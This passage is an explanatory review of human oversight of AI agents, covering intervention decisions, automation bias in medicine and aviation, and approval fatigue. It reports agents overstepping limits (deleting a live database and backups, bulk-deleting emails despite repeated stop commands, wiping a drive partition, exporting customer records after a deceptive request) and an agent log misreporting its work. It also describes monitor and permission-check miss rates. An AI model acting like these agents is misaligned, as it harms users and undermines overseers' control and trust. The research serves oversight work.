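The evidence from real agents is that Yan and colleagues' models made better predictions when they had a memory of past errors. Each model was scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On the coding sessions, memory improved the score for timing by 10.0, which means the model with memory gave the actual timing about 1.2 times as much probability per incident. When the models also had to predict the type of error, the gain was 15.3. On the second dataset, of agents with conflicting goals, the gain was 4.2 per 1,000 decisions, or about 1.15 times as much probability per failure.

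These gains are modest. Their uncertainty intervals exclude zero, but the researchers had already explored the data, and the 95% intervals included zero in an earlier test with only 20 incidents.

Errors could also cluster because some tasks are hard. Whatever the cause, a recent error is a reason for the overseer to watch more closely. If an error in the booking system raised the base rate for the next few changes from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of error after an alarm would be 27% instead of 8.3%, enough to justify the $1,000 shutdown. The cause does affect what the overseer should do next, because correcting the first error will not prevent a second one that comes from the difficulty of the task.

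Yan and colleagues used a simulation to study when a person should take control of a project. In human mode, a person directs the work and decides how much to check, while in autonomous mode a fixed AI policy does the work at a lower operating cost. They trained a program to switch between the modes. Its score rewards the quality of the project and subtracts operating costs and penalties for checking, instability and each handover.

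Starting in autonomous mode, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. Starting in human mode, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge. A version without the memory of when incidents had happened scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than never handing over.

The program was more likely to take control after incidents. During quiet periods it checked less often and was more likely to hand control back. The amount of human control depended strongly on the assumptions. When the simulation started in autonomous mode, the person was in charge 46.4% of the time under standard assumptions, but only 0.9% when each error raised the rate of later errors by half the standard amount. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%.

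The simulation cannot show that taking control works in practice, because it assumes that checking reduces follow-on errors. It also assumes that the overseer sees every incident immediately. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that if detection is slow, errors can build up before anyone reacts, which may make steady supervision more valuable. The theory also does not cover emergencies, because the program chooses only how soon a handover is likely to happen and cannot stop the AI at once.

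### Overriding a system that is usually right

An overseer who replaces a system's answer with their own needs a reason to think they know better in this case. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in every study.

Meehl's broken-leg case describes an exception. A formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the overseer knows that this person has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but a broken leg is enough to settle the question, so the overseer should override the prediction.

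People too often treat an unusual detail as a reason to override a prediction. According to CogSci Summaries, an online collection of notes on research papers, a 1989 article by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians "identify too many 'exceptions'" when they are free to depart from the formula, and that overall accuracy was higher when they followed it every time. One likely reason is that every case has something unusual about it, and people rarely find out what would have happened if they had left the prediction alone.

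Mistaken exceptions can outweigh real ones. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. An overseer spots ten real exceptions and corrects them, raising the total to 960. But the overseer also overrides 40 answers that only look like exceptions. If 38 of those were right, the overrides introduce 38 errors and fix two, so the total falls to 924. That is 26 fewer than the system got right alone, even though the overseer caught ten errors the system could not have caught itself.

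When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding a yes-or-no answer helps only if the person overriding it is right more than half the time. That threshold changes when one mistake is worse than the other. For example, if a scan-reading tool finds no bleeding, a doctor can justify ordering a $100 follow-up scan to guard against a $5,000 loss if there is more than a 2% chance that the tool is wrong.

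People also tend to compromise between their own judgment and an algorithm's recommendation when they should choose one. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people often blend the two. As a result, they rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is not. In the broken-leg case, averaging the two predictions would still give a fair chance that the person goes to the cinema, despite the broken leg.

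Before overriding a system because of a particular fact, an overseer can therefore ask whether the system already had that fact and whether it would settle the matter alone. Suppose an online shop's AI refund agent refuses a claim because the courier marked the parcel as delivered. If the staff know that the courier's van burned with the parcel inside, they should override the refusal. An impression that the customer is honest is much weaker evidence. If the system accepts written instructions, the staff can also add the missing fact and ask for a new answer, which Meehl's clinicians could not do with a formula.

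### When stopping comes too late or fails

Even when an error is likely and the loss would be large, intervening is pointless if e is close to zero. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents and sorts them into 12 types of failure between AI agents and the people using or encountering them. One incident can belong to several types.

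In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it made and carried out decisions itself while people delegated, approved or observed. One coding agent deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds, using an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed deletions. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a deceptive request that looked like routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

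More attentive watching would not have prevented either loss. Limits set beforehand, such as narrower permissions or a required approval, might have.

In another 42 incidents, people tried to intervene and failed. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At an Australian telecoms company, an automated system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

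The taxonomy's category for failures that people could not repair also contains 42 incidents. In one, Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted a whole drive partition. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and switching the agent off. They also observe that the controls that worked were usually outside the interface people used to instruct the agent. A typed "stop" is one more message for the agent to interpret, whereas ending the program doesn't depend on how the agent responds. A deployer can test a stop control by starting a long, harmless task, stopping it from the device the overseer will use, and counting how many more actions the agent completes.

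These incidents cannot show how often interventions succeed, because errors stopped in time rarely become news. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of their differences from the others may come from newer products or from what journalists chose to report.

### Did the intervention help?

An overseer who steps in sees how the run ended but not how it would have ended otherwise, so a run that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded without it. This also affects the rescue and ruin rates in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. These chance differences inflate both rates but cancel out on average in the overall change in success.

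*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying the same moment with and without the intervention. Its agents work in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The software can restore the exact situation before any step of a recorded run. Five times, it restores that situation, carries out a replacement action and lets the same agent continue alone. As a placebo, it also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

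The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers picked steps at random in failed runs and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, evaluators could have credited an intervention with those successes.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incorrect or incomplete email. Seven models proposed a better email that led to success in all five replays, compared with one in five for the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of an earlier refund, which made things worse. None of the five replays succeeded with its change, compared with three of five with the agent's original amount.

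Thirteen AI models each proposed one correction for each of 62 failed runs after seeing the whole record. Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them.

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap. Deployers should therefore not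 assume that a model that explains failures well will also prevent them well.

False alarms did almost no damage to the work in this test, unlike in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that the supervisors supplied a specific action, while the critic only warned the agent or made it try again. Canale and Soulis had also chosen successful runs that nearly always succeeded again when replayed.

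Each intervention still carried a 5-point penalty for the interruption, which becomes important when failures are rare. In the test, 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna prevented failures worth 32.9 points per failing run and raised false alarms on 8 of the 25 good runs. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure, the same performance would prevent about 1.6 points of failure per run on average but lose about 1.8 points to interruptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which raised false alarms on 2 of the 25 good runs, would still produce a net gain.

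All the supervisors were AI models, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent, so the scores are weak evidence about human overseers or other workplaces. The method is more widely useful. A deployer that can restore a test copy of its system can replay its overseers' past interventions and compare them with a placebo. If it can't, because customers have already received the money or the email, it could leave a random selection of low-stakes alarms unanswered and compare those runs with runs in which someone stepped in.

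## Why do people accept wrong answers from machines?

Overseers can judge when to step in only if they form their own view of whether the machine is wrong, and often they don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports bleeding because the software highlighted a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing something the machine did not flag, as when the radiologist overlooks a real bleed that the software left unmarked.

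A person and a machine can also make the same mistake independently, because some cases are hard for both. The mistake is automation bias only if the person would have done better without the machine's output, so a study needs a way to find out what the person would have done without it.

### The cockpit experiments

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, as cockpit computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights where they could make two kinds of error: missing a problem that the automation failed to report, and following its incorrect advice. They attribute both to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information themselves.

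Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show a fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. An airliner can fly with one engine off, so acting on a doubtful fire warning may be the safe choice, but the pilots could first have checked the other indicators with very little effort.

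That test had no comparison group. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that had one. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right.

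The aid was correct for 88 of the 100 events. It gave no alert for six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

The students with the aid still did better overall:

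| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and removed about 0.52 when it failed. If people relied on it just as much, it would raise the total score as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. A deployer who looked only at total scores would see an improvement and miss that users had become much worse at catching the aid's failures.

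The students made these errors without trusting the aid blindly. They guessed that it was about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable at giving correct instructions, when it was 94% reliable at both. They followed most of its wrong instructions even though they thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong.

### Lapses of attention or a saving of effort?

Before 2010, researchers usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is watching a machine too little because it seems to be working well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that attention links them. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students had to track a target constantly, so the gauges were an obvious thing to watch less once the aid was monitoring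 them. Their account also covers commission errors, because someone can look at an instrument that contradicts the advice without taking in what it shows.

The other explanation is that people skip checks when the expected loss from errors is too small to justify the effort. If 1% of an online shop's refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs $50, the expected loss is 50 cents per refund. Staff who skip a $3 check are choosing sensibly, although they will approve every wrong refund. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong refunds would find that staff approved all of them and might call this a severe bias.

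*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites research that supports this second account. People weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes, and they over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. For instance, they would take more care to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email than to classify the mood of a tweet.

Both explanations predict that people will miss errors when a machine is usually right, so that finding alone cannot separate them. Three changes to an experiment could:

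- Raise the reward for catching an error. People who are saving effort should check more and catch more, while people whose attention is overloaded should improve less.
- Add a second task without changing the rewards or the time a check takes. If people then miss more errors, attention is the likelier cause.
- Put the contradicting evidence directly beside the advice. A check now takes almost no effort, so people who still follow the advice are either failing to take in the evidence or giving it too little weight.

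The existing evidence is mixed. In Skitka's experiment, the students doubted the aid and needed only a glance to check it, which favours the attention account. But they took part for course credit and may have cared little about their scores.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues that gives more direct evidence about where people look. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Only incorrect prompts changed the readers' gaze. This fits the attention account, but readers might also have decided to spend less effort on areas the AI had not marked. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

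Both explanations can be true of the same person. A reader may sensibly decide to check less and then also overlook a cancer they were trying to find.

### How far wrong advice misleads doctors

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists had to assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

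| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves and made 30% of the later ones wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. No patient's care depended on the answers. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so each drop combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of a helpful one. The study shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

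In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial of doctors using a chatbot. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references.

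Half the physicians, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's original recommendations, which contained no errors. The other half got similar recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's overall score was about 28 points lower on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants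 in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so these averages may include physicians who never saw the planted errors.

The trial was small, and its error rate of one case in two is much higher than a doctor would normally meet. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the training, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the effect but cannot show whether it reduced it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians with no advice might have scored between the two groups, so some of the 14-point difference may be the benefit that good advice gave the first group.

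*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. This time all the physicians received the flawed advice, and half also saw warnings about its likely accuracy. The warned group scored 7.6 points higher, which implies that the others had accepted errors they could have caught.

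A Spanish trial shows why a comparison without AI matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the doctors saw suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. In the rest, the software generated suggestions but hid them from the doctors.

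When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the apparent deference was therefore doctors independently making the same mistake as the AI. Seeing the suggestion may have added 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the suggestion biased doctors at all. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

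None of these experiments involved real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites evidence from actual care that clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and that in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

People also accept wrong advice from other people. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in judging advice.

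### What strengthens the bias

**Difficulty of checking** is an explanation with reasonable support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI as tasks become more complex. However, 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, so the evidence is weaker for professionals.

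In medicine, Sánchez contrasts tools that mark a spot on an image with chatbots that propose a diagnosis. A doctor can check a spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Randomised trials found that the image tools improved detection, while the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in the review found no improvement. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking could explain the different results, but presents this as a hypothesis because the tasks differ in many other ways.

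There is more direct evidence for **inexperience** as a cause, though it comes from small studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient 77.3% of the time when the estimates were accurate, but only 45.3% of the time when they were misleading. Advanced residents did almost as well with misleading estimates (89.3%) as with accurate ones (90.7%).

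The advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who were right only 45.5% of the time when given it. This may be because the residents read findings already put into words, and the misleading risk estimates they saw differed from the accurate ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, while Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. Experience may protect people mainly when the evidence is clear enough for them to be confident in their own reading.

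**Fluent output** is a plausible cause, but there is little evidence for it. Sánchez found no study that tested whether confident, well-written answers increase automation bias. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy wording. The closest evidence is from a study of quiz players choosing between AI answers, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, although coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was correct. The style may not have caused the trust, because the explanations came from different AI agents and the researchers did not vary them one feature at a time.

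**Time pressure** should increase the bias under both accounts, because checking takes up more of the available time and people have less attention to give it. The firm evidence is about a related problem, having several tasks at once, which is when Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. Qazi and colleagues gave both groups the same 75 minutes in their first trial, so they did not test the effect of a deadline there.

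**A good early record** may also lead people to accept wrong answers. Dratsch and colleagues built trust by giving ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which good first impressions of an AI led people to over-rely on it later. Some of this trust is reasonable, because a good record is evidence of reliability. But ten correct answers are weak evidence, since by the rule of three they are compatible with an error rate of up to about 30%.

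### When people reject correct advice

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which people reject or ignore correct machine output. Some clinicians made it decades before chatbots existed by finding too many exceptions to statistical formulas. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found that people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after learning it was more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts.

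*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested fifty physicians on difficult written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Under-reliance could explain this result, since the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions. They may also have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers, and the trial did not measure which happened.

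The mammography study also shows under-reliance. When the suggested category was correct, the very experienced radiologists chose a different one 17.7% of the time. If they behaved the same way when reading 1,000 mammograms with a system that is wrong on 5% of them, they would depart from about 168 of the 950 correct suggestions and give a wrong rating on about 27 of the 50 mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Most of their errors would then come from rejecting correct advice, even though they would be much more likely to err when the advice was wrong.

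People would probably behave differently if the system were more reliable. One missed cancer can also matter more than several overcautious ratings. Still, experiments that plant many errors give people many chances to over-rely and fewer to under-rely. A study of a highly accurate system would do the reverse.

### Recording the answer before and after the advice

To separate the two mistakes, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice and then let them change it. In a yes-or-no task there are four informative outcomes:

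| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps their answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

von Felten and colleagues, following earlier work by Schemmer and others, turn these into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the bottom row where the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the top row where the person keeps their answer. Both would be 1 for someone who always knew whom to trust. When the first answer and the advice agree, the case doesn't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

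Two reviewers can have the same accuracy but opposite faults. Suppose each judges the same 1,000 insurance claims. Before seeing the AI's advice, each reviewer is right on 800 claims, and the AI is right on 900. Only the AI is right on 150 claims, and only the reviewer is right on 50. The reviewer and the AI agree on the other 800 and are right on 750 of those.

| | Correct switches to the AI (out of 150) | Correct answers kept (out of 50) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
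|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reviewer | 90 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 88.5% |
| Trusting reviewer | 130 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 88.5% |

Telling both reviewers to be more careful with the AI would make sense for the trusting one but could make the sceptical one worse.

A simpler method compares only the advice with the final answer. It counts everyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice as over-relying, including people who had already made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used this method. In the Spanish trial, it would have counted all of the 55.8% as over-reliance.

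Gor and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after AI advice in a competition, where they had good reason to think. The 23 experienced quiz players played in teams, each with two AI teammates, and made 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt an AI's answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where one could have helped, and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Under-reliance was therefore more common than over-reliance, although both were rare.

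When one AI teammate backed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of teams with a correct answer abandoned it.

The balance changed when teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI answer on its own. They could mute an AI teammate that kept making mistakes. In 73% of cases they muted it later than would have been best, and in 18% they muted an AI that was still useful, about 10 questions too early in a round of 20.

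Quiz players confer with teammates and care about winning, so these rates may not hold for a tired clerk working alone. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer can also change their behaviour, because it makes them do the work that automation bias would normally lead them to skip. The results may therefore understate over-reliance in jobs where the AI's answer appears first. The Spanish trial avoided this problem by hiding the suggestions in randomly chosen consultations, but it compares groups of cases, so it cannot identify which individual decisions the AI changed.

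## How well do people catch the errors of AI agents?

In most experiments on automation bias, people judge one answer at a time. Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a long series of actions, any of which can do harm before there is a result to check.

Programmers who use agents therefore have to check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. An agent that deletes data or reads a file of passwords while it works may leave no sign in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other programmers, 67% said this, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

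### Many steps and a task to finish

An agent can work for a long time between a user's messages. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a typical stretch of work by Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure from three months earlier.

Anthropic also looked at agents that customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. One likely reason for the gap is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

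The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users would rather do something else while an agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company run three web tasks at once. The participants could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser, read its log and take over at any time. They still ended up with a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order,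 the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart when only two were there. These counts leave out any errors that the participants caught and fixed before the end.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue resembles what happens with security warnings on computers, which people notice less the more often they see them.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests from AI agents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share may be higher because people do not always notice such a change in themselves.

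Many users also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Even attentive users can miss an agent's errors when an approval prompt gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything, and the user cannot tell what it will do from reading the request.

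### One dangerous command among many

A high approval rate alone cannot show how many dangerous commands people miss. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

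Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
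|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

The testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did not get worse. Approval fatigue would explain the testers' drop, but it could also be partly because people who click without reading get through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who reached 50.

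With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The figure is less certain to apply to other people. The testers were not working on their own code, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual.

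### Does it matter how rare the danger is?

People caught far more in two other tests. In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. The participants blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

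The other test was an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 of the players' decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

| Test | Who decided | How common harmful or unrequested actions were | Share of these refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
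| Ting Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% of commands | About two-thirds |

One explanation is that people look harder for something they keep finding. But the tests also differ in other ways. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and answered only 18 requests, and Wauters's players knew their job was to find threats. If rarity is the main reason, normal work should resemble Anthropic's experiment more than the other two, because a programmer may answer hundreds of prompts without seeing a dangerous one.

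People also approve some kinds of unrequested action more readily than others. Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but an unrequested public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some may have wanted the call, since it could have been useful. The study counts approving any action the task did not require as a failure of oversight, even when the user was happy to have it.

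### The missing false alarms

A high hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's report of the experiment doesn't give for either the testers or the automated check.

Tests on other data fill part of this gap. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported on a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, in which the automated check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The independent test *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a much higher miss rate on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, partly because the check did not monitor some file edits.

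False alarms matter a great deal when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the rates from March, the automated check would block about 8 of the harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the necessary actions. At their rates, people would stop 6 harmful actions and refuse about 590 harmless ones. Real users would probably change their behaviour long before refusing that many, most likely by approving more of everything.

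The disruption from each false alarm matters too. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the mistake adds one extra attempt. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

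Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible, since a user can compare a plan with what they want, while judging a shell command requires technical knowledge of its effects. But a user might also reject a sound plan because they prefer another design or have just thought of an extra feature, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, in which case users would reject plans more often even if they reviewed both equally carefully.

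Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that programmers pay most attention to whether the agent is doing the right work. When asked why they step in, 65% said because the agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be less common, so the survey does not show that programmers overlook them.

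### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how clearly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

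The comparison involves real work, unlike the experiment, but users chose whether to approve actions themselves or rely on the automated check. People who handle live systems, where agents have more opportunities to do serious damage, may prefer to approve each action themselves. Manual sessions would then contain more harm even if human reviewers were just as good as the automated check.

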